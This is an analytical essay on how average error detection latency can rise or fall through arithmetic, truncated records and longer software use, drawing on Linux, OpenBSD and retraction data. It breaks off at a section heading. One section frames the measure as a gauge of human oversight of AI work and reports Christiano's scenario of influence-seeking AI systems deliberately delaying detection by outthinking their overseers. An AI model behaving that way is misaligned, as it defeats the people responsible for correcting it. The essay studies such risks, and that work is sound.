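# Alternative explanations for rising error detection latency

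## What error detection latency measures and what a rise is taken to mean

Error detection latency is the time between when an error is made and when it is discovered. If an accountant mistypes a figure in March and notices it in May, the latency is two months. Security researchers measure it for software flaws, and people who study scientific publishing measure it for retracted papers. Some researchers now want AI companies to measure it for errors in work that AI systems produce, because a rise might mean that people are losing the ability to check that work.

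Latency can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how well anybody checks, and it is hard to tell which reason applies. Most of the evidence comes from software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) and retracted papers, because those fields keep dated records of errors. Applying this evidence to AI work is an extrapolation.

An artifact is a finished piece of work that may contain errors, such as a program, a paper or a plan. A latent error is one that nobody has found yet. An escaped error is one that got past the review before release, whether or not anyone finds it later.

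### Five dates in the life of an error

Suppose that a programmer writing a city's water-billing software enters the wrong rate for one class of household in January 2020. The city starts using the software in July 2020. An auditor notices the wrong rate in January 2023, the city tells the public in April, and another programmer corrects it in May. The error now has five dates (made, released, found, reported, fixed), and anyone who wants a "latency" out of them has ten pairs to choose from. In months:

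| From | to released | to found | to reported | to fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made | 6 | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| released | | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| found | | | 3 | 4 |
| reported | | | | 1 |

By the definition above, the latency is 36 months. An analyst who counts from release gets 30 months, and one who can see only the repair gets 40. Both have counted correctly. The 4 months from found to fixed measure how fast the city acts on a known error, so a city with excellent auditors but slow programmers would look bad on that figure.

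Real records seldom hold all five dates. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, studied 10,912 operating-system flaws and could not get a discovery date from any of the databases they used. In place of the date a flaw was created, they used the public release of the earliest affected version. The median time from that release was 1,364 days to public disclosure and 1,410 days to a patch. The dates also have no fixed order. The median time from disclosure to patch was minus one day, meaning the typical patch came out just before the disclosure, probably because researchers often warn vendors privately.

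The starting date is also hard to determine. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the time from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that removed it, across eleven open-source projects including Linux and Firefox. Programmers often don't know which change introduced a flaw, so the researchers traced the lines around each fix back to the changes that had last touched them and took a weighted average of those dates. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were already known. On average it overstated the lifetime by a tolerable 117 days, but the standard deviation of the error was more than 900 days. A single estimate is therefore close to worthless, so they rely only on averages of twenty or more estimates.

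People also dispute which date ought to stop the clock, and a change of convention can lengthen a published figure by itself.

### The discovery rate

Any latency figure depends on a discovery rate, *h*, which is the chance per year that somebody finds a latent error, given that nobody has found it yet. Statisticians call this rate a hazard. It applies to short stretches of time, so the chance of discovery on any one day is about *h*/365.

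The simplest assumption is that *h* stays constant as an error ages. Then the share of errors still undetected after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the mean wait is 1/*h*. With *h* = 0.5 a year, the mean wait is two years. Half of the errors are detected within about 1.4 years, and roughly one in seven is still undetected after four.

A constant *h* describes software fairly well. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes, which averaged 1,501 days, closely follow the curve that a constant rate would produce, at least up to about 5,000 days (98% of their data). That mean implies an *h* of about 0.24 a year, but their lifetimes end at the fix rather than at detection, and their sample leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. In the operating-system data of Lidestri and Rowe, which include flaws without a patch, patching slows markedly after about five years, and an estimated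 18% of flaws remain open at ten. This may be partly because vendors drop support for old products. A constant *h* is a convenient assumption that probably suits some kinds of artifact better than others.

If people get worse at finding errors, the yearly detection rate *h* falls, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the mean wait from two years to four. Analysts don't observe *h* directly, so they infer a lower *h* from a rise in the average age of the errors that people found. That inference is safe only if nothing else that affects the average has changed.

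### Grouping by introduction cohort or by discovery year

To find a trend, an analyst has to group errors either by the year they were made (an introduction cohort) or by the year they were found (a discovery year). The water-billing error belongs to the introduction cohort of 2020 and to the discovery year 2023.

These groupings measure different things. If auditors find two errors in 2023, one from 2022 and the other from 2013, the average latency for discovery year 2023 is five and a half years. That average describes how old the errors found in 2023 were, not how long errors from 2022 or any other year usually go undetected.

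Most published averages still group errors by the year of discovery, which is convenient because an analyst at the end of 2023 has every error found that year. The list of errors introduced in 2020, by contrast, stays incomplete until someone finds the last one, which may never happen. Alexopoulos and colleagues similarly group errors by the year they were fixed, and find that the average lifetime rises by about 43 days a year. They consider an optimistic and a pessimistic explanation for the rise, neither of which is that people have become worse at finding errors.

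At least one study of AI-written code groups issues by age. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks 464,900 issues that AI-written changes introduced into public code, of which 22.7% were still present in the latest version. The share was 28.2% for issues three to six months old and 19.4% for those six to nine months old, though it did not fall steadily with age across all the cohorts. These figures measure repair, so they bear on discovery only indirectly, but the same grouping by age would suit a study of latency.

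### Why a rise alarms people

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known statement of the underlying fear in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. Whether Bob votes for Alice is easy to measure, so anyone who wants his vote can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Trial and error cannot settle whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. That requires understanding what one is doing and why it should help. Because machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, Christiano expects it to favour what people can measure over what they can't.

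People will respond by using proxies, such as profit for value to customers, or reported crime for crime. Strong optimisation then makes each proxy a worse measure of what it stood for. In his example of law enforcement, complaints fall and people feel safer, but eventually this happens because officials hide failures and suppress complaints. He thinks people will notice such gaps and improve the proxies for a while. As the system grows more complex, this work will become too hard for human reasoning and will also be done by trial and error. He doubts that there will be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails."

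Christiano does not mention detection latency, so the connection is an inference. Optimisation against a measurement removes the errors that show up on that measurement. The remaining errors look fine on everything that people measure, and finding them takes the kind of understanding that he expects people to lose. For those errors *h* falls, and people discover them only when the consequences are too large to miss. If the consequences never get that large, the errors are never found and never enter the average, which makes latency less reliable as a warning sign. The second half of the essay adds a harsher case, in which AI systems that seek influence can deliberately avoid or delay detection by outthinking whoever is watching them.

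People want something to measure because a gradual loss of control should leave traces well before it is complete. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that dealing with this loss requires detecting and quantifying it. Among other measures, it suggests tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether humans can still follow their own laws.

### Proposals to track human oversight

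The proposed metric closest to error detection latency is "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", one of fourteen in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) for tracking how far AI takes over AI research. A company would draw random samples of AI-generated outputs, such as proposed code changes and analyses of experiments. For each output, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped the reviewer, and any defects and their severity. It would also record whether each defect was found during review, after review but before production, or after production. The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

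Chan and colleagues say that more frequent defects would suggest a widening gap between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. They don't say what a longer time until discovery would suggest, and a reader could easily assume something alarming. They do warn that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors, and that a defect in a scientific paper may surface only long after publication.

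Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that such figures are lagging indicators and that nobody has said what value should make a company stop. The objection about lag is hard to answer, because an error with a latency of three years enters the figures three years after somebody made it. They would rather have independent auditors question staff about the work. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers another list of indicators. It suggests watching how often humans review or intervene in AI work, but its summary of indicators has no measure of time to discovery.

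How often people review work is a weaker guide to how well they catch errors than it may seem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants oversaw AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The participants did check the agents' work, by running tests and looking at results, but where a defect gave no outward sign, none of these checks turned up the evidence needed to reveal it. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at detecting defects varied a good deal. A manager could not have used their activity or confidence to find where oversight was failing, which is the best argument for measuring when errors come to light.

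Engineers who run AI systems in production already use a related measure, mean time to detection, which normally runs from the start of an incident rather than from when the underlying error was made. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends keeping it as short as possible but acknowledges that harms without a clear onset may take longer to detect. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the mean at minutes to hours for infrastructure failures and at months for another class of failure, so an average over all incidents is nearly meaningless without the mix of failure types. Missing records can also cause delay, even for a skilled reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes "detection delay" as a measurement for cases where diagnosis depends on information that nobody kept.

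### Absolute and relative erosion

"Losing the ability to check" can mean two things. Absolute erosion means that people find fewer errors of the same kind and difficulty than they used to. Relative erosion means that people check as well as before, but the work now exceeds what they can check. One could tell them apart by giving today's reviewers a ten-year-old program, with the same errors and the same reading time that reviewers had then. The erosion is absolute if they find fewer errors than the earlier reviewers did, and relative if they find just as many but miss errors in current programs.

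Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as oversight needed minus oversight achieved, which is similar but not identical to the distinction between relative and absolute erosion. Researchers who lose their firsthand knowledge of a codebase because they no longer work on it have suffered absolute erosion. A large increase in AI output that needs review causes relative erosion. But Chan and colleagues count AI errors that are harder to notice as a loss on the human side, whereas a reviewer who would still catch all the old errors has lost nothing in absolute terms.

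There is some evidence for both. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does, and in leading open-source AI projects they find more code and fewer human review comments per line. That fits relative erosion, with the same people reviewing more work, but reviewers who had simply stopped bothering would produce the same pattern. On skill, they cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI use impaired understanding, code reading and debugging among developers learning a new programming library. This result is more about people failing to acquire skills than about experienced reviewers losing them. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive. Some errors may also be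 undetectable to any reviewer who sees only the finished output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes this point in arguing for supervision while an agent is still running.

Four families of explanation compete with erosion when latency rises:

- The average can rise through arithmetic alone, when the number or mix of errors shifts while *h* for each kind stays where it was.
- Artifacts can stay in use for longer, which gives their errors time to grow old, or become more complex, which makes their errors harder to find.
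- Reporting rules can change, and with them the errors that enter the records and the date that stops the clock.
- Better tools can dig up errors that lay unnoticed for years, which raises the average age of what people find just as checking improves.

A rise that comes entirely from arithmetic, reporting rules, better tools or longer use is not evidence of absolute or relative erosion. Longer use gives old errors more time to turn up, however good the reviewers are. Greater complexity can explain a rise without absolute erosion, because reviewers may be as skilled as before, but it still implies relative erosion, which means that the work has outgrown their ability to check it. More training might restore a lost skill, but it would do much less for reviewers who have kept their skill and now face programs that nobody could read in the time available.

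## How the average can rise when checking has not changed

The average age of the errors reviewers find can double or halve even if their skill, time and tools stay the same, and with them the discovery rate *h*. This is because the average also depends on how fast new errors arrive and how far back the records go. In published data on software bugs and retracted papers, these two effects are large enough to make the same records look like progress or decline, depending on how an analyst sorts them.

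### Growth and decline in new errors

Take all the errors that reviewers find this year and ask how many of them are *a* years old. If the number of new errors grows at a rate *g* a year, fewer errors arrived *a* years ago than arrive today, by a factor of e^(−*ga*). Of the errors that did arrive then, only a share e^(−*ha*) has stayed undetected until now. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(*h*+*g*)*a*), which is the familiar curve for a constant rate, with *h* + *g* in place of *h*. The mean age of the errors found in a given year is therefore

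1/(*h* + *g*)

while the mean wait is still 1/*h*. The two agree only when *g* is zero. The formula assumes that the growth has gone on long enough for the mix of ages to settle, and *g* is a continuous rate, so the yearly change looks a little different from *g* itself:

| Growth rate *g* | New errors compared with the year before | Mean age of errors found, with *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% more | 1 year |
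| 0.25 | 28% more | 1.3 years |
| 0 | the same | 2 years |
| −0.25 | 22% fewer | 4 years |
| −0.4 | 33% fewer | 10 years |

Average latency rises when the rate of new errors falls. If a developer's AI systems made 22% fewer mistakes each year than the year before, its average latency would rise from two years to four. The same rise would occur if errors arrived at a steady rate and reviewers' discovery rate halved, so the average alone cannot distinguish fewer errors from worse detection. If new errors decline faster than people find the old ones (*g* below −*h*), the average keeps rising indefinitely.

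In the extreme case, new errors stop, and the mean age of the errors found rises by one year every year because no young errors join the pool and those still in it keep getting older. Suppose a company withdraws an AI model that had been making errors at a steady rate, but keeps tracking the errors it left behind. With *h* = 0.5, the errors found in the model's last days have a mean age of two years, and those found three years later have a mean age of five. The reviewers are as good at finding errors as before, but they find about 39% fewer each year because fewer are left.

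Rapid growth in AI output lowers the average instead. If output grows by 65% a year and errors grow with it, the mean age of found errors falls from two years to one, which a manager might mistake for better reviewing. Once the mean has settled at one year, reviewers find only one error for every two that arrive, and the stock of latent errors also grows by 65% a year.

A boom can also hide a decline in reviewers' performance. If *h* drops from 0.5 to 0.25 while new errors grow at 0.25 a year, the mean settles at 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or two years, the same as before. The mean rises only after growth stops, and it rises slowly, reaching 2.6 years after four years of flat output and 3.3 after eight, on its way to four. An analyst who saw that rise would probably look for a recent problem with the reviewers, but after a long boom the problem would have begun more than a decade earlier.

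*Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* counts 271 nursing papers that journals retracted in a wave in 2023, 222 of which were published in 2022. Papers retracted for misconduct took an average of 1.42 years to be retracted, compared with 2.33 years for honest errors, and the study attributes the shorter time for misconduct largely to the 2023 wave. Some of that speed was real, since publishers were deliberately targeting recent fakes. But a large batch of recent bad papers lowers the average regardless of how quickly journals retract older ones.

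### Young records

Records have to start somewhere. If a company began dating its errors two years ago, its records can't contain a three-year-old error. With steady output and records that go back *L* years, the mean age of the errors found is

1/*h* − *L*/(e^(*hL*) − 1)

The second term is the amount by which short records lower the mean, and it shrinks as the records lengthen. With *h* = 0.5, the mean is 0.84 years when records go back two years, 1.55 at five years and 1.93 at ten. A company would therefore see its average latency more than double as its error log grew from two years to ten, even if the same reviewers did the same work equally well. Better archives would not help much with AI-written work, because the work itself is too recent to contain ten-year-old errors.

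The effect is large enough to matter for published trends, such as the rise of about 43 days a year that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in vulnerability lifetimes. If the true mean wait in the formula is set to their mean of 1,501 days, a project whose history lengthens from ten years to fifteen would show a rise of about 41 days a year from the longer history alone. The close match is partly luck, since the projects differ in age and the 1,501-day mean comes from incomplete records. Still, researchers can't attribute a rise of that size to a change in checking without first ruling out the age of the records.

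Assuming a constant *h* probably understates the problem. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) models the repairs that followed 53 releases of Linux and finds that repairs slow as a release ages. After the first 200 days, the cumulative number of repairs grows roughly with the cube root of the time since release. If that curve held from the first day, the mean age of found bugs would always be about a quarter of the length of the record, so it would keep rising as the record grew.

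### Bugs in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its programmers keep a public history of every change, and a programmer who repairs a bug is expected to add a line that begins "Fixes:" and names the earlier change that caused it. The time between the two changes is the bug's lifetime, which again ends at the repair.

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 of these pairs. She first looked only at the 9,876 repairs from 2025 and found a mean bug lifetime of 2.8 years. Over the whole history, the mean was 2.1 years and the median 0.7. These figures cover bugs of every kind, and the mix affects the average. For security flaws in the same kernel, Cook (2016) reported an average of roughly five years.

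The rise from 2.1 to 2.8 could be read as a decline in checking. Qu attributes it to two things: programmers in 2025 were finding and fixing very old bugs, and the full history includes all the bugs that people introduced and fixed within the same year. The first is plausible, but the second can't be the whole answer, because the 2025 fixes also include many recent bugs.

The average can rise partly because the record gets longer. The kernel's current history begins in April 2005, so a bug repaired in 2014 could appear at most nine years old, while one repaired in 2025 could appear as old as twenty. Qu's longest-lived bug, at 20.7 years, is almost as old as the record, and the true maximum must be higher. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, counted 355 repairs of bugs traced to the first entry in the history, which means that those bugs were already there when the record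 began.

Two details in Qu's data fit this reading. Bugs in the networking code averaged 5.2 years among the 2025 repairs and 2.9 over the full history, while bugs in the graphics code averaged 1.4 years in both. A longer record should raise the average for bugs that people find slowly and leave it alone for those they find fast. (A burst of digging in old networking code would produce the same contrast, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

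Slowing growth may also have raised the average. Corbet's count of bugs introduced per release climbs for years and then levels out at 1,200 to 1,400. Under the formula, the average age of found bugs should rise once the climb ends. Some of the climb, however, only reflects programmers learning to use the tag.

An earlier count from the same tags gives a further comparison. Smackerel of Opinion's *Kernel commits with "Fixes" Tag (revisited)* (2019) found that programmers had repaired half of the bugs within 151 days and about 69% within a year. Seven years later Qu's figures were 0.7 years, or roughly 255 days, and 57%. The two analyses may have filtered their data differently. Still, a reader with only these numbers would conclude that Linux programmers had become much slower, and Qu's figures by year of introduction appear to show the reverse. The last column here gives the time that had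 passed, from the middle of each year, when she collected the data in January 2026:

| Year introduced | Bugs | Mean lifetime | Found within a year | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 9.9 years | 0% | 15.5 years |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 3.9 years | 31% | 11.5 years |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 1.7 years | 54% | 7.5 years |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 0.8 years | 69% | 3.5 years |

Mean lifetime falls by more than nine years between the first row and the last, but the data omit errors that nobody has found yet, an effect called right truncation. A bug from 2022 that takes ten years to find will not enter the data until 2032. Every recent cohort therefore looks quickly checked, because it includes only the errors that people found quickly. The formula for young records applies here, with *L* as the time since the cohort's errors were made. At a constant *h* of 0.5, a cohort's observed mean lifetime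 is 1.93 years after ten years and 0.84 after two, so a table of cohorts would show a large improvement even though checking had not changed.

Qu warns about this herself. She calls the data "right-censored", a closely related term that statisticians usually use for known cases whose end they have not yet seen, whereas nobody knows that the undiscovered bugs exist. For a fairer comparison, she uses the share of bugs found within a year, which rises from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. She calls this real progress.

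The 0% is an artefact of how repairs were recorded. According to Corbet, the "Fixes:" tag in its present form first appeared in kernel version 3.12, in October 2013. The table behind his article, *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, shows no tagged repairs before that version, then 2, 104 and 112 in successive releases, and 2,112 in version 6.0. To count as found within a year, a bug from 2010 needed a tagged repair by the end of 2011, and there were none. Programmers surely repaired many of those bugs in 2010 and 2011, but without the tag that Qu's program searches for.

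The 9.9-year mean for the same cohort is also too high. If *h* is constant or falls with age, discoveries at young ages are at least as common as those at older ages, so the mean age at discovery can't exceed half of the 15.5 years available, or 7.75 years. A mean of 9.9 implies that early discoveries are missing. The tag could record a typical bug from 2010 only when it was between about 3.3 and 15.5 years old, and the middle of that range is 9.4 years. The 9.9-year mean therefore mainly reflects when programmers used the tag, and is very weak evidence of how long bugs from 2010 stayed hidden.

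The 31% for 2014 is also too low, for the same reason. The kernel's instructions to contributors, *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*, did not describe the tag until Keller (2014) proposed the wording in June of that year. Releases in 2014 had fewer than a tenth as many tagged repairs as those in 2022. Missing tags remove quick discoveries from the old cohorts, and truncation removes slow ones from the new cohorts. Both make checking appear to speed up.

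The comparison between 2018 and 2022 is better because the tag was in wide use throughout that period, but truncation still affects it. Qu's percentages are shares of the bugs found so far, and bugs introduced in 2018 have had four more years to be found. A rough correction can start from the repairs made in 2025. About 13% of those bugs were between five and ten years old, or some 250 repairs for each year of introduction. Younger bugs are found faster, so programmers might find another 300 to 400 bugs from 2022 in each of the next four years. If they do, the 2022 cohort will then be as old as the 2018 cohort was in January 2026, and its share will have dropped from 69% to about 61%, still above the 2018 cohort's 54%.

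A little independent evidence supports some real improvement. Smackerel of Opinion compared only bugs repaired within 50 days, and found that programmers repaired them slightly faster in versions 4.10 and 4.20 than in 4.0. Kernel programmers probably do find new bugs sooner than they used to, but by far less than the difference between 0% and 69%.

### Retracted papers

The same reversal appears in a study of scientific publishing. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) measured the months from publication to retraction for 2,047 retracted papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. When the papers are grouped by publication date, the average fell by about half, from 49.82 months for the 714 papers published up to 2002 to 23.82 months for the 1,333 published later. When the same papers are grouped by retraction date, the average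 rose 14%, from 29.60 months for retractions up to 2002 to 33.81 months for those from 2003 on.

Steen and colleagues searched the database in May 2012. By then, journals had had more than thirty years to retract papers from the 1970s, but at most 112 months to retract a paper from 2003 and 16 months to retract one from 2011. The researchers acknowledge as an important limitation that journals may yet retract many recent papers, "which could eventually increase the time-to-retraction for recent articles." They still list faster retraction among their findings. They also find that journals are reaching further back in time to retract papers, which could be true even if journals are retracting new papers faster.

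They argue that if misconduct and error had simply become more common, the time to retraction, grouped by year of retraction, would not change. That is true only once the number of bad papers has been steady at its new level for some years. While the number is still growing, the average is 1/(*h* + *g*), so growth lowers it. The rise they found, from 29.60 to 33.81 months, may therefore understate how far back editors were reaching.

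They estimate how many retractions are still to come by assuming that journals will keep retracting papers at the historical pace. For example, by 2012 journals had retracted 151 papers published in 2010. Historically, about 68% of eventual retractions come within three years, so the expected total is 221. This is a sensible way to correct a count, but it can't show whether the pace has changed, because it assumes it hasn't.

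A few people can also move the average. In 2011 journals retracted 374 of the papers in the sample, and 97 of those came from just two research groups, led by Joachim Boldt and Naoki Mori. Boldt's papers were retracted after 79.7 months on average and Mori's after 56.4. If the other 277 had averaged 33 months (an assumption, close to the overall mean), the two groups' papers would have raised the year's average to about 43 months. This is a composition effect, in which the average rises because the mix of cases changes, without editors becoming slower on either kind of case.

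Later studies of retractions often repeat the comparison by publication date. *Retractions in cancer research* gives an average time to retraction of 2.3 years for papers published from 2005 to 2014, 7.3 years for those from the decade before, and almost 24 years for older papers. In *Two Decades of Scientific Misconduct in India*, Sharma (2024) reports that Indian papers from the 1990s took about 15 years to be retracted, and interprets the shorter times since then as a sign that journals are acting against misconduct. Sharma may be partly right, but these averages would fall steeply even if journals had always worked at the same pace.

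Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, take more care and leave out papers published after 2021. They report that the median time to retraction fell from about 21 years for papers from 1992 to about 2 years recently, and conclude that detection has become faster. Their cut-off makes the counts of retracted papers more reliable, but it helps less with comparing times to retraction, because by late 2025 a paper from 1992 had had 33 years to be retracted and a paper from 2021 only four. The 21-year median also fails the check that the kernel's 2010 figure failed, because it is more than half of 33 years. Early retractions of papers from 1992 must be missing or unusually rare, perhaps because journals in the 1990s seldom retracted papers.

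Venturini and colleagues provide a usable value for *g*. The share of papers that journals eventually retract doubles every 5.6 years, a growth rate of about 0.12 a year before counting the growth in publishing itself. With *h* = 0.5, that alone lowers the mean age of retracted papers from 2 years to 1.6. If the growth ended, the mean would gradually rise again by nearly five months, which could easily be misread as journals taking longer to retract papers.

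Wadhwa, Rasendran and colleagues (2021) dealt with truncation in *Temporal Trends, Characteristics, and Citations of Retracted Articles in Cardiovascular Medicine* by giving each of the 445 retracted cardiology papers they studied the same five-year follow-up. This excludes a 1995 paper retracted after twelve years, because a 2012 paper that would take as long to be retracted could not yet have appeared in their data. More recent papers were still retracted sooner (P = 0.04), and removing the author with the most retractions did not change this result.

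This is the best evidence here that retraction really has sped up, though it is thin. The test compares only seven publication periods, and the researchers had to merge two early ones that held two papers each. The five-year limit also excludes the 23% of retractions that took longer, which matter most to anyone worried about long-hidden errors.

Studies in other fields find less change. *Retractions in Rheumatology* (Vettori and Iudici, 2026) reports median times to retraction of 21, 16 and 17 months for the 2000s, the 2010s and 2020 to 2023, with no significant trend across 381 papers. *Continued use of retracted papers* groups 7,766 biomedical retractions by year of retraction and finds a median time since publication of three years or less in every year. Growth in the number of bad papers affects that grouping, so a flat trend could hide a modest change in either direction, but the result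 is hard to reconcile with a fall from 21 years to 2.

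## Longer-lived and more complex work

Growth in errors and short records change average latency even when the work stays the same. Average latency also rises if people keep artifacts in use for longer or take on work in which errors are harder to find. The share of errors they find rises with longer use but falls with harder work.

### When artifacts stay in use for longer

An error stops being latent when somebody finds it. It also drops out of sight when people stop using the artifact that contains it, because few companies search a program they have scrapped. Let the retirement rate, *m*, be the chance per year that people stop using an artifact, given that they still use it. After *a* years, a share e^(−(*h*+*m*)*a*) of the errors is still undetected in an artifact that is still in use. The mean age of the errors people find is therefore

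1/(*h* + *m*)

and the share of errors they ever find is

*h*/(*h* + *m*)

With *h* = 0.5, the two move like this:

| Retirement rate *m* | Average time in use | Mean age of errors found | Share of errors ever found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.0 year | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 1.33 years | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 1.67 years | 83% |
| 0 | no limit | 2.0 years | 100% |

Suppose a company used to scrap its programs after two years on average and now keeps them for ten. Its average latency rises by two-thirds, from 1 year to 1.67, but it finds 83% of its errors, up from 50%. The extra errors are mostly old ones that it would previously have scrapped along with the program. However, if the company writes programs at a steady pace, it eventually has five times as many in use, and together they contain two-thirds more latent errors.

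The average depends only on the sum *h* + *m*, so it would rise by the same amount if the company kept scrapping programs after two years and *h* fell from 0.5 to 0.1. With 100 new errors a year, the number that people find each year would rise from 50 to 83 if programs lasted longer, but fall to 17 if reviewers got that much worse.

Retirement enters the formula the same way growth did in 1/(*h* + *g*). Grouping errors by introduction cohort removes the effect of growth but not the effect of retirement, because in every cohort people can find an error only while its artifact is in use.

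Parts of an artifact can also be removed before anyone finds the errors in them. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a flaw that a programmer introduced into Linux in 2015. About a year later, someone tidying up the code removed it without marking it as a security problem. Six months after that, a new feature brought it back, and this time programmers fixed it within a month. If the flaw had not returned, it would probably never have entered a vulnerability database. Rewriting code removes errors that nobody knows about, so a project that rewrites less will find more of its errors and take longer to find them.

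The same could easily happen with AI-written work. If a company first uses AI to write throwaway scripts and later to write systems that run for a decade, *m* falls and latency rises, even if the same people check the work equally well.

Longer use can also lower *h*. Qu found that 30% of kernel bugs were fixed by the person who introduced them. Authors who leave are no longer there to fix their own bugs. She also notes that much of the kernel's core networking code dates from the mid-2000s and that fewer developers now review it, because it works. Where the people who understood an artifact have moved on, a rise in latency that began with longevity may include some absolute erosion.

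### Old code in OpenBSD

Much software stays in use for a long time without changing. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, over seven and a half years and fifteen releases. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the period began. At least 61% of the code in the last release had also not changed since the first, so old code probably supplied most of the vulnerabilities because it made up most of the system, rather than because it was worse.

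Any flaw from the original code that somebody reported in the study's final year was more than six years old, no matter how good that person was at finding flaws. This alone raises the average age of the flaws people find.

Ozment and Schechter also found that reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. If *h* was constant and nobody rewrote the code, that fall implies an *h* of about 0.19 a year, or a mean wait of roughly five years, though an exponential curve did not fit their data well. The fall suggests that the old flaws were running out, but a drop in searching would produce the same fall, and the researchers had no measure of how many people were looking or how hard.

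By their counts, the original code made up between 61% and 65% of the system from release 3.3 on but accounted for only 15 of the 33 vulnerabilities found, or 45%. The original code may have been getting cleaner, or people may have preferred to search new code, which included attractive targets such as encryption software.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and collected 263 vulnerabilities. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in almost every release, although newly added code is not clearly safer than code added earlier. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, had a median lifetime of 1,073 days if introduced before 2011 and 603 days if introduced later.

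Right truncation could account for all of this apparent speed-up in detection. Flaws introduced after 2011 had at most about nine years to be found. If developers kept adding overflows at a steady pace and *h* stayed at the level that gives a median of 1,073 days, a nine-year window would lower the observed median to about 600 days, almost exactly what Shi and colleagues report.

### Vulnerability lifetimes and the age of code

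Alexopoulos and colleagues report that vulnerability lifetimes rose by 42.78 days a year, the best-documented increase of this kind, and they examined code age as a possible cause. They linked 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects to the changes that fixed them, and could estimate lifetimes for 5,436. The mean lifetime was about four years overall, but it ranged from 2.1 years in the Chromium browser to 8.7 years in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

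The trend also differs between projects. Lifetimes clearly rose in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server. They appeared to rise in four other projects with less data, and showed no particular trend in the remaining four, including Firefox. The method of estimating lifetimes does not seem to have caused the rise. For 867 Linux vulnerabilities whose origins were known, actual lifetimes rose by 155 days a year and estimated lifetimes by 163.

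To measure code age, the researchers took each project as it stood on 1 July of each year and looked up when each line had last changed. Average code age and average vulnerability lifetime both rose in Linux, Chromium and Apache, and both fell slightly in Firefox.

Firefox is the most informative of the four projects because its code did not age and the flaws its programmers fixed did not get older, whereas any two quantities that rise over the same years will appear to be related. Its programmers worked in the same period as the others, presumably with similar tools. This is good evidence that longevity drives much of the rise, but it comes from a single project. The two measures are also not independent, since both depend on when somebody last changed a line. Reformatting much of the code would make both the code and its flaws look younger.

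The retirement formula explains why the two should move together. If programmers rewrite lines at rate *m* and the amount of code grows at rate *g*, the average line is 1/(*m* + *g*) years old, while the average error that people find is 1/(*h* + *m* + *g*) years old. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

*h* = 1/(mean age of errors found) − 1/(mean age of all code)

Suppose the average line in a project is eight years old and the average error is four years old when found. Then *h* is 1/4 − 1/8, or 0.125 a year. If the average age of the code rises to twelve years and *h* stays the same, the average error will be 4.8 years old when found. Latency will have risen by almost ten months without any change in how well people check.

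The formula assumes that new code contains as many errors per line as it used to, that *h* doesn't depend on age, and that the mix of ages has stopped changing. If new code now has fewer errors per line, the formula underestimates *h*. It is still more accurate than taking *h* to be one divided by the mean lifetime, which would give a fall from 0.25 to 0.21 in the example. The same correction applies to the 0.24 a year implied by the mean lifetime of 1,501 days, because that figure is the sum of *h*, *m* and *g*, so *h* is probably lower.

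Alexopoulos and colleagues noticed that the gap between code age and vulnerability lifetime was widening in some projects, such as Chromium. They suggest that the oldest parts of the code may be maturing, so that people stop finding flaws there. That may be true, but the gap would widen even if they weren't. In the example, it grows from 4 years to 7.2 with *h* constant and all parts of the code equally mature.

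They also propose comparing projects by the ratio of vulnerability lifetime to code age. This ratio is more useful than the gap because, under the same assumptions and with a steady amount of code, it equals the share of errors that leave the code undetected. In the example, that share falls from 50% to 40%.

### Two readings of older vulnerabilities

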